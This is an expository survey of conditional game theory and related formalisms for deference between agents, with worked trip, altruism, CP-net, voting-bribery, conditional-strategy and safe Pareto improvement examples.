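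| Searchers | Communication radius | Nodes visited per agent | Node efficiency | Distance per agent | Distance efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents | 2 | 40 | 56% | 17.3 | 50% |
| Three agents | 3 | 52 | 71% | 21.5 | 67% |
| One agent | none | 121 | 92% | 46.3 | 94% |
| Slow single searcher | none | 111 | 100% | 43.5 | 100% |

The single satisficing agent did well, visiting only 9% more nodes than the slow searcher even though it decided one step at a time. Larger teams finished with less travel per agent but duplicated more work. Five agents made about 200 visits in total to cover 100 nodes. Archibald and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting point, the need to stay close, and nodes where agents had to wait and relay messages. The five-agent team also had a shorter radius than the three-agent team, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from team size.

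Agents in the middle often stopped exploring and stood still to keep the others in contact. Archibald and colleagues call this emergent, since nobody programmed an agent to act as a relay. But the programmers forbade every joint move that broke contact, so when two agents moved apart, a third often had to stay between them.

The simulation is weak evidence for the rest of the theory. Its agents had no conditional utilities, and their individual scores were not totals of the group's scores, so the negotiation theorem did not apply. Agents gave way to each other's wishes only to break ties, when those with more unvisited nodes nearby got priority. Archibald and colleagues do not report how far q fell or set a floor for it. They also did not compare their method with other ways of coordinating teams, so the results show that it works but not that it works better.

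### Two ways to give way

An agent can thus become more accommodating either by lowering q or by making its utilities depend on what others want. The table below shows how these differ in the trip example by listing what B accepts. B's selectability is 0.7 for north and 0.3 for south in every row. In the first two rows, B's costs are 0.5 for each direction whatever A wants. In the last two, they depend on A as described earlier.

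| B's costs and threshold | If A wants north | If A wants south |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs, q = 1 | north | north |
| Fixed costs, q = 0.5 | north or south | north or south |
| Costs depend on A, q = 1 | north | south |
| Costs depend on A, q = 0.85 | north | north or south |

Lowering q with fixed costs makes B tolerant enough to go south, but B is just as willing to go south when A wants north. No value of q can make B respond to A's wishes while B's benefits and costs are both fixed. Conditional costs make B responsive, but at q = 1 it accepts only one of the two directions in each column unless benefits and costs match exactly. Conditional costs alone therefore cannot give B the flexibility that a lower q provides.

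The last row combines the two. This B insists on north if A also wants north, and is open to either direction if A wants south. That is a sensible way to begin a negotiation, because B keeps north as an option without insisting on it when A disagrees.

An observer cannot tell from a single concession whether tolerance or responsiveness produced it. If A wants south and B agrees to go, the observer would also have to see what B accepts when A wants north. The published examples do not separate the two either. The graph search varied q without conditional utilities, while the analyses of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ultimatum game used conditional utilities and kept q at 1.

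## When agents defer to each other

In the trip example so far, B defers to A and A defers to nobody. Suppose A also defers to B, with a small deference weight of 0.2. A's inclination for north stays at 0.1, and B keeps its inclination of 0.7 and its weight of 0.5. Each of them now has a table.

| | If the other wants north | If the other wants south |
|---|---|---|
| A's utility for north | 0.28 | 0.08 |
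| B's utility for north | 0.85 | 0.35 |

A cannot settle its preference without knowing B's, and B cannot settle its own without knowing A's.

### Why the first theory excluded loops

Conditional game theory at first banned such loops, and its aggregation theorem assumed acyclicity. The chain rule has to start with an agent whose preferences are categorical, and a loop has no such agent. Multiplying the two conditional utilities anyway gives 0.238 for the case where both want north, 0.012 where only A does, 0.252 where only B does and 0.598 where neither does. These scores add up to 1.1 instead of 1. Dividing each by 1.1 corrects the total, but the result contradicts B's own table. A's utility for north becomes 0.227 and B's becomes 0.445, while the table gives B 0.464 when A's utility is 0.227.

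In 2018 Stirling and Tummolini discussed a case where influence runs both ways. Two people approach a doorway from opposite sides, and the doorway is just wide enough for them to pass if both keep right or both keep left. The model has an arrow in each direction, but each person responds as if the other's preferences were categorical. In the trip example, A would assume that B is fixed at 0.7 and arrive at 0.22, and B would assume that A is fixed at 0.1 and arrive at 0.40. Both assumptions would be wrong because each person's value changes.

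### Repeated rounds

The natural fix is to let the agents keep responding until nothing changes. Ross and colleagues credit this extension to Ross and Stirling (2021), but *Social influence diffusion and coordinated decision making on networks* (Stirling and Tummolini, 2017) had already covered loops of influence as well as one-way influence.

In each round, B responds to A and then A responds to B. The table follows them twice, once with A starting at its own inclination and once with A starting out wanting only north.

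| | A, starting at 0.1 | B's response | A, starting at 1 | B's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.85 |
| After one round | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| After two rounds | 0.166 | 0.433 | 0.175 | 0.4375 |
| After three rounds | 0.1666 | 0.4333 | 0.1675 | 0.43375 |

The sequences approach 0.167 for A and 0.433 for B, so both agents favour south. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by the product of the two deference weights, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because a change in A's utility changes B's by half as much, and that change in B's utility then changes A's by a fifth as much.

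This process has the same mathematics as a Markov chain, a model of something that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An example is a weather model in which tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. Ross and Stirling's method multiplies the two agents' tables to get a "closed-loop" matrix, which describes one full round. A's matrix is as follows.

| | If A starts wholly for north | If A starts wholly for south |
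|---|---|---|
| A's utility for north after one round | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A's utility for south after one round | 0.75 | 0.85 |

A standard theorem about Markov chains guarantees that the rounds converge, whatever the starting point, if some power of this matrix has only entries greater than zero. In other words, after some number of rounds, every starting wish must contribute at least a little to every final wish. The matrix above meets the condition at once. The settled state is its eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1, which means the list of utilities that another round would leave unchanged. As Ross and colleagues note, one can calculate it directly without going through the rounds. For A's utility for north, a, the equation is

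a = 0.25a + 0.15(1 − a),

which gives a = 0.15/0.9, or 0.167.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If A gives north a utility of zero whatever B wants, A's matrix will always contain a zero, yet the pair settles immediately.

With more agents, the method must track combinations of wishes. Ross and colleagues work out a case with four people who all influence each other and can each contribute $50, $25 or nothing to a common fund. One person revises their wish in response to the other three, then the next person does, and so on around the group. Each step needs a matrix for the 27 combinations of three people's wishes. For ten people with three options each, the matrix would have 19,683 rows and as many columns. In a network without loops, an engineer can calculate every agent's final preferences in a single pass, starting with the agents who defer to no one, which is one practical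 reason to keep the ban on loops.

### What the settled state means

In the settled state, each agent's utilities are exactly what its own table gives in response to the other's. Using i for inclination and d for deference weight, the trip formula gives A a final utility for north of

[(1 − d_A) · i_A + d_A(1 − d_B) · i_B] / (1 − d_A · d_B),

and the same expression with A and B exchanged gives B's. Each result is a weighted average of the two inclinations. A ends up with eight ninths of its own and one ninth of B's, and B with five ninths of its own and four ninths of A's. Their disagreement about north shrinks from 0.6 to 0.267. With this formula, mutual deference always narrows a disagreement and can never make the two swap sides, as people do when each politely insists on the other's choice.

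Ross and colleagues allow a round to be either a real interval of time or a step in a calculation. The difference matters if deference is strong. With weights of 0.9 and 0.99, influence shrinks by only about a tenth per round, so it takes about 20 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial strength. Two people deciding on a trip would probably stop talking before then, so the settled state would poorly predict what they want when they stop. Software agents could find the settled state without a conversation by solving the equation.

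The settled state does not depend on the starting point, so a model with fixed tables cannot represent some lasting effects of earlier events. In the hostile takeover example, the positions that board members form after an early e-mail would fade with each round, and the e-mail would make no difference in the end. To represent its effect, a modeller has to change the tables, for example by giving members a lower deference weight once they have made up their minds.

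The settled state determines each agent's utilities, but the concordant utility also depends on who responded last. If B responds to A's final utilities, the concordant utility of both wanting north is 0.167 × 0.85 = 0.142. If A responds to B's, it is 0.433 × 0.28 = 0.121. Because the two values differ, framing invariance fails.

The requirement would hold if A had the table that Bayes' rule produced earlier, with 0.2125 for north if B wants north and 0.025 otherwise. A would then settle at 0.10 and B at 0.40, and both calculations would give 0.085 for the case where both want north. People who write their tables independently have no reason to satisfy the requirement. Ross and colleagues can still solve the final game, because they use only the individual utilities and standard concepts such as Nash equilibrium. But an engineer who wants a group utility would have to decide which agent responds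 last.

### When nothing settles

If both weights are 1, each agent wants only what the other wants. One round then returns A's utilities unchanged, whatever they were at the start. If A speaks first and reports its inclination, both end up at 0.1 and go south. If B speaks first, both end up at 0.7 and go north. If they speak at the same time, they swap positions forever. The convergence condition fails because the closed-loop matrix has zeros that remain after any number of rounds. *Taking into account another's preferences*, an online forum discussion of mutual altruism, describes the familiar version, in which each person keeps saying that they want to do whatever the other wants.

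Very slight independence ends this. If A's weight is 0.99 and B's is 1, both settle at A's inclination of 0.1, even though A gives it a weight of only 0.01. The next table shows how sensitive the result is when both agents defer strongly.

| A's weight | B's weight | A's final utility for north | B's final utility for north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.433 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
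| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.645 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.99 between the two agents changes the destination, because the slightly less accommodating agent gets its way, even though both would look extremely accommodating to an observer. In the last row, B still has a weight of 0.5 but ends up exactly where it started, because it defers to A's wish, which is only a copy of its own. A designer who wants a group of very deferential agents to behave predictably therefore has to control small differences between their weights or add a rule for breaking ties.

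A different failure occurs when A copies B completely and B wants the opposite of whatever A wants. If A starts at 0.1, B goes to 0.9, A follows to 0.9, B moves to 0.1, and the cycle repeats. The only fixed point is 0.5 for both. The eigenvector shortcut would give this point without showing that the agents never reach it, so a modeller has to check the convergence condition first.

Preferences do settle when the opposition is milder. If A has its weight of 0.2 and B is the contrary B from the earlier table (0.35 for north if A wants north, 0.85 if A wants south), A's utility for north goes from 0.1 to 0.24, then to 0.226, and approaches 0.227. B's approaches 0.736, so the two agents still disagree about where to go. If both were completely contrary, A's wish would be the same after each round, as with mutual full deference, except that the two would always want opposite things.

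### Utilities that contain each other

Economists met the same problem earlier, in models where people care about each other's happiness. If Person 1's value depends on Person 2's, which depends on Person 1's, the definition seems never to end, as Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, point out. For two people the simplest version is

U_A = u_A + a · U_B and U_B = u_B + b · U_A,

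where u is what a person gets from the outcome directly, U is total utility, and a and b measure how much each cares about the other. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U_A = u_A + a · u_B + ab · U_A,

and therefore

U_A = (u_A + a · u_B) / (1 − ab).

The two-way trip is an example of this system. A's table gives U_A = 0.08 + 0.2 · U_B, and B's gives U_B = 0.35 + 0.5 · U_A. So a and b are the deference weights, and the formula gives U_A = (0.08 + 0.2 × 0.35)/0.9 = 0.167, the same value as the Markov chain.

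The factor 1/(1 − ab) is the sum of the series 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which arises because A enjoys an outcome, enjoys B's pleasure at A's enjoyment, and so on. A commenter in *Taking into account another's preferences* compares this to reflections in a pair of mirrors. If ab is below 1, the factor is a positive constant and does not affect how A ranks outcomes. A then ranks them the same way as someone who gives B the same weight a but counts only what B gets directly. The factor does matter if a or b differs between the outcomes, as it might between an evening together and an evening apart.

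This bears on a disagreement about how to model altruism. Simon and colleagues report that Bell and Keeney argued in 2009 for counting only the other person's direct value, to avoid double counting. Simon and colleagues prefer to count the other person's total value, including altruism, because it represents that person's preferences more accurately. They find that one can usually rewrite such a model in terms of direct values alone. For two people with fixed weights and ab below 1, the choice affects only how one interprets the numbers.

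Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when a system of this kind gives each person a unique utility for every allocation of goods. He shows that the well-behaved systems are those whose weights form a matrix with a dominant diagonal. Roughly, one can choose units in which each person's own coefficient is larger than the sum of the weights on everybody else. For two people who care about each other, the condition reduces to ab < 1. Bergstrom also extends the theory to infinitely many people, so it can model a family line in which each generation cares about others.

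*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects examples of what goes wrong outside this range, some of them from David Pearce's work in the 1980s. If each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, no pair of utilities satisfies both equations. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can be at 0 or both at 1, so the couple may be happy or unhappy in identical circumstances. If each person's utility is their own consumption plus twice the other's utility, the equations have one solution, in which both people are better off when either of them consumes less. Pearce called such a case unstable. If one person loses a unit of utility, the other loses two, the first then loses four more, and the losses keep growing, even though the equations have a finite solution.

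Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* had turned such paradoxes into a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love both spaghetti and each other. Hatred can also cause such paradoxes. In an example Bergstrom constructed for Ray and Vohra, Hatfield and McCoy each have a utility equal to their enjoyment of their own whiskey minus twice the other's utility. In the only equilibrium neither drinks, though both would be better off if both drank.

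The conditional version avoids the explosive cases because each row of a table adds up to 1, so neither a deference weight nor the product of two can exceed 1. It still fails to give a unique solution when both weights equal 1. An agent with a weight of 1 has no direct stake left, so the two equations become U_A = U_B and U_B = U_A, which have infinitely many solutions. In the economists' system, by contrast, people with weights of 1 can still have a direct stake, and then the equations may have no solution.

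The limit also excludes some recognisable behaviour. *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange* (Bergstrom, 1971) describes an odd quarrel in which each person insists that the other take the bigger share. Suppose that a large slice of cake is worth 2 to whoever eats it, a small one is worth 1, and each person gives the other's enjoyment a weight of 1.5. Eating the large slice is then worth 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and leaving it to the other is worth 1 + 3 = 4, so each refuses the large slice. This calculation holds if they care only about each other's enjoyment of the cake. If they cared about each other's total utility with the same weights, ab would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the system would be unstable.

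### Altruists who coordinate badly

Well-defined preferences do not guarantee a good result when each person controls part of the outcome. The economist Kenneth Corts showed this with a simple game-theoretic model in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), finding among other things that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents do not have.

In an invented example, two neighbours each have time to water one garden. A garden is worth 3 to its owner if the owner waters it, 2 if only the neighbour does, and 0 if it stays dry.

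| | II waters own garden | II waters I's garden |
|---|---|---|
| **I waters own garden** | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| **I waters II's garden** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Selfish neighbours water their own gardens whatever the other does, and both get 3. Now suppose that each adds a share w of the other's payoff to their own. Watering their own gardens is still an equilibrium, but if w is above 1/2, so is watering each other's, even though both then get only 2. Neither would switch back alone, because they would gain 1 while the other lost 2, and they would count that loss as more than 1.

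Ross and colleagues first determine the agents' final preferences and then look for the equilibria of the resulting game. Their method can run into the same problem, because two agents with definite final preferences may still need a way to choose between two equilibria.

This appears to conflict with Ray and Vohra's main theorem that every equilibrium in their class of games is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The theorem holds for love, hate and any mixture of the two, but it assumes that other people affect a player only through their happiness. In the garden game, a neighbour cares who holds the watering can, however happy that person is. Most situations where people have to coordinate are like this, and Ray and Vohra do not suggest that their class of games is common.

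Corts also found that moderate altruism, where people care about others but care more about themselves, can lower total welfare even without a coordination problem. In one example, a parent decides whether to support a grown-up child, and the child decides whether to work. The parent's payoff is listed first.

| | Child works | Child does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent gives support** | 7, 14 | 0, 18 |
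| **Parent gives no support** | 8, 11 | 8, 0 |

If both are selfish, the parent gives nothing and the child works, for a total of 19. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of one half, the parent prefers to give support whatever the child does. The child then prefers not to work, because gaining 4 outweighs half of the parent's loss of 7. The total falls to 18 because this weight is enough to make the parent generous but not enough to stop the child from taking advantage of it. With a weight of 1 each, the parent would give support, the child would work, and the total would be 21.

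## Other formal languages for deference

Conditional game theory makes one agent's preferences depend on what another agent wants. Some other formal languages do the same without numbers, and others make an agent's choice depend on the other agent's actions or commitments. These approaches can lead to different outcomes. Suppose A and B want to travel together but buy their own train tickets, north or south. A prefers south but buys a ticket north, guessing that B prefers north. If B responds to what A wants, B buys a ticket south and they miss each other. If B responds to what A does, B buys a ticket north and they travel together. B could also respond to something A has committed to beforehand, such as an agreement to toss a coin.

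### Ranking one feature at a time

A CP-net (conditional preference network) ranks outcomes feature by feature. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues developed it in *CP-nets* (2011; first published 2004) for software that helps people choose products, because few users can give a utility for every product. For each feature, the user says which value is better and which other features, called its parents, that preference depends on. Each statement applies only when everything else is equal, so saying that a round table is better than a square one means only that it is better than a square table of similar height, wood and price.

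In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, but the choice of wine depends on the soup:

fish ≻ vegetable
fish : white ≻ red
vegetable : red ≻ white

One dinner is better than another if a chain of improvements, each changing one feature, leads from the second to the first. A diner who starts with vegetable soup and white wine can improve the dinner by switching to red wine, then to fish soup, then back to white wine. This chain ranks all four dinners, and it places fish soup with the wrong wine above vegetable soup with the right wine, although the diner never compared those two. A preference about a parent feature always outranks a preference about a feature that depends on it.

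This priority causes trouble with the train tickets. Suppose B wants to match A's ticket but leans north, and so would also like A's ticket to be for the north. If A's ticket is the parent feature, B ranks "A north, B south" above "both south", which is absurd for someone who wants company. Making B indifferent about A's ticket is worse, because an outcome would then be better than itself. "Both north" beats "A north, B south", which is as good as "both south". "Both south" in turn beats "A south, B north", which is as good as "both north". Boutilier and colleagues give the same pattern as an example of statements that no ranking can satisfy.

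The statements become consistent if each ticket depends on the other. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner with this kind of preference, who wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. Both matching trips are now preferred to both mismatched ones. But B can no longer express a preference for the north, because "both south" and "both north" differ in both tickets, and no chain of single-ticket improvements leads from one to the other.

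If the features do not depend on each other in a loop, a program can easily find the best outcome by giving each feature its best value, starting with those that have no parents. Comparing two outcomes can be much harder, because a chain of improvements may have to change a feature and later change it back. For features with two values, Boutilier and colleagues give a fast method if the network is a tree, with at most one parent per feature. For some other networks without loops, they prove that the comparison is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that the comparison is PSPACE-complete when loops are allowed, and so at least as hard. They do this by rewriting planning problems as comparisons between two outcomes of a CP-net. Planning problems, in which a program looks for a series of actions that leads from one state to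 another, were already known to be PSPACE-complete.

An ordinary CP-net describes one agent's preferences, conditional on features of the outcome. B's statements make B's preferences depend on A's ticket, not on A's wishes, so they cannot express deference in the sense used so far. The same is true of the ballots in *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024), where a voter's approval of an option on one issue can depend on the outcome of other issues.

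### Influence between voters

Maudet, Pini and colleagues (2012), in *Influence and aggregation of preferences over combinatorial domains*, let one agent's statements depend on another's preferences. Their examples come from a family buying a car. A parent might say, "if my daughter prefers the yellow color for the car, I will follow her", and otherwise keep to their own inclination. Each person has a separate copy of every feature, so the daughter's colour is the colour that she favours. For the tickets, the statement

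A: south :: B: south

means that if A's first choice is south, B's becomes south too. B needs no statement for the case where A wants north, because B then simply keeps its own inclination. Where influence and inclination conflict, influence wins.

All agents announce an inclination, then revise simultaneously until nothing changes or an earlier state returns. As before, two fully deferential agents who start out opposed keep swapping positions forever. Maudet and colleagues prove that if the influence statements are read as ordinary CP-net statements, the stable states are exactly the outcomes that no single change would improve. There is no stable state when one agent copies its partner and the partner always wants the opposite. Goldsmith and colleagues use statements of this form to show how a CP-net can be inconsistent.

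On a feature with two values, such as north and south, B either follows A or does not. B can still defer on only some features, for instance by following A on the destination but not on the means of transport.

The group then votes, and the result can depend on when it does. Suppose two friends want to go north and a third wants to go south. For a northern trip, the first and third would take the train and the second would drive. For a southern trip, the third would drive. If the friends vote on the destination first, north wins, and then the train wins by two votes to one. If each friend forms a complete plan before any vote, the third plans to drive south. The friends then vote separately on destination and transport, and they go north by car.

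### Bribes and false reports

Influence also matters to an outsider who wants to buy the result. *Modeling influence in multi-agent preference aggregation over combinatorial domains*, by Maran, Maudet and colleagues, studies a briber with a limited budget who pays voters to change their preferences. A version of the paper appeared in 2013 as *A Framework for Aggregating Influenced CP-Nets and its Resistance to Bribery*. Influence can make bribery cheaper, because a briber who pays a leader also gets the leader's followers for free. But if each voter has a single price that covers any change, deciding whether the budget is large enough to get the desired result is NP-complete.

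The proof by Maran and colleagues uses leaders who influence three followers each. The briber can afford k leaders and needs 3k followers, so it must find k leaders who share no followers, which is a well-known hard problem. Leaders can share a follower only if that follower has several leaders. One of the theorems they derive from this construction allows each voter at most one leader, so the proof does not quite fit that theorem.

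The problem becomes easier if voters charge the same price for every feature and the group votes on one feature at a time. The briber can then find the cheapest plan quickly for several common patterns of influence. The simplest is a group that follows a single guru, because the briber has to pay only the guru. *On the Hardness of Bribery Variants in Voting with CP-Nets* (2014) reports that earlier research on voters with CP-nets had also found most kinds of bribery easy to compute. Even where the problem is NP-complete, this is weak protection, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases and a briber may accept a plan that is cheap but not the cheapest.

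Voters can also gain by lying about what they want. Maran and colleagues give an example with five voters, A to E, choosing between options 0 and 1. A and B follow each other, D follows C, and E follows D. B and C favour option 1 and the others favour option 0. If all are honest, A and B swap positions forever. If the rule for such cycles is to return to the initial inclinations, option 1 loses by two votes to three. But if B pretends to favour option 0, A and B agree at once and there is no cycle. C's influence then spreads to D and on to E, and option 1 wins by three votes to two.

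A better rule for cycles would remove the incentive to lie in this example. If the group had chosen a state from within the cycle, four voters would have favoured option 1 anyway. Maran and colleagues conclude that, under a rule of this kind, a voter gains nothing by misreporting on a feature when nobody influences anyone negatively.

### Preferences as conditions in a logic program

In *Logical conditional preference theories*, Cornelio, Loreggia and Saraswat (2015) write preferences in Datalog, a programming language made up of if-then rules. A rule can compare outcomes that differ in several features, so B can now say that "both north" is better than "both south". A rule can also drop the requirement that everything else be equal, as in "I prefer fish to meat, no matter what the dessert is".

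The condition of a rule can itself be a preference. In their example, John and Mary work in the same office and need to travel separately. In simplified notation, Mary's rule is

Mary: Manchester ≻ Oxford, if John: Oxford ≻ Manchester.

The program derives Mary's preference only if it can derive John's from the other rules. B's deference to A has the same form:

B: south ≻ north, if A: south ≻ north.

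This condition compares two outcomes, whereas a conjecture in conditional game theory specifies only a favourite. If the trip could also go west and A liked west best, B could still respond to A's preference for south over north.

The language cannot express "unless". If B has the rule above and also a standing preference for north, the two contradict each other as soon as A wants south, because neither overrides the other. The programmer therefore has to write a separate rule for each case. With mutual deference, where A and B each prefer south on condition that the other does, the program derives neither preference if no other rule applies. In an influenced CP-net, both wanting south would be a stable state.

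All the rules contribute to one ranking of combined outcomes, and John's preference is whatever that ranking implies about changing his destination. The rules therefore cannot represent a disagreement between John and Mary about where John should go. Representing a manager and an employee who disagree about a release date would require a separate copy of the date for each of them, as in an influenced CP-net.

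Preferences that depend on other preferences are harder to compute with. Without such conditions, comparing two outcomes is PSPACE-complete, as it is for CP-nets with loops. With them, it is EXPTIME-complete, and the worst cases provably take time that grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding the best outcome also becomes harder, because a single rule may require comparing two other outcomes. Cornelio and colleagues tested a program on problems with up to 200 features and found that the time to reach the best outcome grew with the square of the number of features. They used only ordinary CP-nets without loops, so the tests don't show how well the program handles rules like Mary's.

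### Responding to what others do

An agent can respond to what others do without knowing their preferences. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's conditional preferences, which concern following a rule if others follow it, partly work this way. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) applies the idea to games. A conditional strategy, such as "I go on vacation if you go", is a function that gives a player's action for every combination of the other players' actions.

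For the tickets, suppose the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B buys north | B buys south |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys north** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A buys south** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

If A buys south whatever happens and B copies A, the only pair of tickets that fits both strategies is the one where both go south. If both copy, two pairs fit. If A copies and B does the opposite, no pair fits. Bastianello and Ismail say the players have an agreement if one fitting outcome is at least as good for everyone as any other. Otherwise they have a disagreement, and each gets the worst payoff in the game. Since neither player can wait for the other to move, we can imagine them submitting their strategies to a computer or a trusted third party.

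Two players who copy each other get nothing under this rule, although each would have been content to follow the other. Bastianello and Ismail also consider a version in which a disagreement gives the average payoff, here 2.5 each. In both versions, A does better by insisting on south while B copies, so copying each other is not an equilibrium.

They prove that every game has an equilibrium in conditional strategies without randomising. In the proof for two players, one player responds as well as possible to every action of the other, who chooses the best action knowing those responses. In the ticket example, B copies A, and A buys a ticket south. If the roles are reversed, they both go north, so in each case the player who does not adapt to the other gets its favourite trip.

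Conditional strategies can also make cooperation stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each robber can adopt the strategy "refuse if the other refuses, and otherwise confess". Both refusing and both confessing are consistent with these strategies, but refusing is better for both, so they agree on it. A robber who always confessed instead would make the other confess too, and would get a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

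More generally, with two players, an outcome can result from an equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee itself. In the ticket game, neither player can guarantee itself more than 0, so in some equilibria A and B travel to different places. With three players, there is always a Pareto optimal equilibrium. With four or more players, if disagreements have the worst payoff, every outcome can result from an equilibrium, because the players can use strategies under which deviating alone only causes a disagreement.

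Bastianello and Ismail therefore propose a stricter concept, in which no group of players can all gain by deviating together. Such an equilibrium exists in every two-player game, but they give a three-player game without one. One does exist if some outcome gives at least two players their highest payoffs in the game.

### Responding to what others have committed to

A and B might leave the booking to software agents that bargain well but unpredictably. The programs might fail to agree and buy tickets to different places, each choosing its owner's favourite. Agreeing on a destination beforehand is difficult for A and B, because each may expect their own program to win.

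In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for instructions that help every party no matter how the representatives would have bargained. In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide what to demand. If both commissions send troops to claim the desert, a devastating war follows. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send no troops, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one.

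A similar arrangement works for the tickets. The programs first state their demands, north or south, without buying anything. If both demand the same direction, A and B go that way. If the demands clash, A and B toss a coin to decide where to go together, which is worth 2.5 to each on average. But the programs must still value a clash at 0. If they valued it at 2.5, each would do better by insisting on its owner's favourite whatever the other did, and every trip would be decided by a coin toss. An owner whose program would have won the bargaining would then get 2.5 instead of 3. Valuing a clash at 0 gives the programs no reason to bargain differently from before, so the only change is that a clash does less harm.

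The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Given these assumptions, the new instructions are a *safe Pareto improvement*, meaning they are certain to leave every party at least as well off as before.

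A still needs a reason to trust B. A's instruction could be to use the new arrangement if B's instruction matches, and otherwise to buy a ticket south. If B withdrew, it could then get at most 2 by following A, and the new arrangement never gives B less than that. B can protect itself in the same way by threatening to buy a ticket north. Each instruction is conditional on the other party's instruction, rather than on that party's wishes or the ticket it buys.

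Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, achieve something similar without giving anyone false goals. Their example is a version of Chicken in which two players can each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, so no sensible player would do it.

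The players agree to choose between symbols for daring and swerving, and commit to real actions and payments for each combination. If only the first player chooses "dare", the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, so the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, and 3 becomes 4. No result is worse than before and everyone's incentives stay the same, but keeping them the same requires some deliberate harm. If both choose "dare", they must carry out the real collision with a probability of 5/12 and swerve otherwise, which gives each of them −2 on average.

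In experiments with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between players made safe improvements more common and larger. Other recent papers extend the idea. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs renegotiate whenever their first choices would lead to an inefficient result, much like the coin toss for A and B. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who has to pick a game for two people without knowing how they will play it.

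None of this requires A to care about B. Each party gives up something only if the other does too, and A likes the north no better than before. Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast their method with earlier work by Amartya Sen and Werner Raub that is closer to conditional preferences. In that work, both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma tell their representatives to prefer cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, and the only one that is Pareto optimal. If only one player gives this instruction, both representatives still defect.

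### Numbers, knowledge and strength of preference

The table compares what each approach needs in the two-person trip.

| Approach | B responds to | Numbers | Strength of A's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilities | what A wants | on a scale shared by A and B | counts |
| Influenced CP-nets | A's announced first choice | none | ignored |
| Logical rules | A's ranking of two outcomes | none | ignored |
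| Conditional strategies | A's action | none to write a strategy | ignored |
| Safe Pareto improvements | A's instruction | each party can use its own scale | can affect the bargaining |

Influenced CP-nets and logical theories do without numbers, which avoids the problem of putting two people on one scale. But B then treats A's mild preference for the south the same as a desperate one, whereas conditional utilities let B give way only if A's preference is strong enough. The number of people who want something can partly replace the missing information about strength. Maudet and colleagues allow a statement to depend on several people at once, as when a parent favours green only if both spouse and son want the small car. A designer could therefore have B give way only if two others want the same thing.

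Conditional strategies need little information about payoffs. A player can write one without numbers, and a ranking of the outcomes is enough to find the equilibria, unless disagreements give average payoffs. With safe Pareto improvements, each party can use its own payoff scale, but the parties need a common unit if they want to pay each other. They also need to know enough about each other's payoffs to be sure the new arrangement is better for both.

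Each approach also relies on different evidence about A. Wishes are hard to verify, and the example with five voters shows that people can gain by misreporting them. B can see which ticket A buys, but that choice may be misleading, as when A buys north only to please B. Instructions avoid both problems if the other party can read them and nobody can change them later. Software agents can meet these conditions more easily than people can, because they can show each other their code.

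## Coordination and bargaining

Travellers who prefer different destinations have an obvious reason to find coordination difficult. Game theory also struggles with cases where everyone agrees which outcome is best. The simplest is a game called Hi-Lo:

| | II chooses High | II chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **I chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **I chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players are in equilibrium if both choose High. They are also in equilibrium if both choose Low, because a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. Real players easily settle on High, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't favour it. Michael Bacharach saw the same structure in football's offside trap, where the defenders run forward together to leave an attacker offside. The trap beats ordinary defending only if every defender runs. Hofmeyr and Ross accept Bacharach's view that a theory of how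 groups act together must explain why people choose High, and argue that conditional game theory does.

### Hi-Lo with conditional utilities

Utilities have to add up to 1, so the first player's payoffs become 2/3 for both choosing High, 1/3 for both choosing Low and 0 for a mismatch. The second player's utilities depend on what the first most wants:

- If the first player wants both to choose High, the second puts all its weight on that outcome.
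- If the first player wants both to choose Low, the second puts all its weight on that.
- If the first player wants a mismatch, the second divides its weight between the two matching outcomes according to its own inclination.

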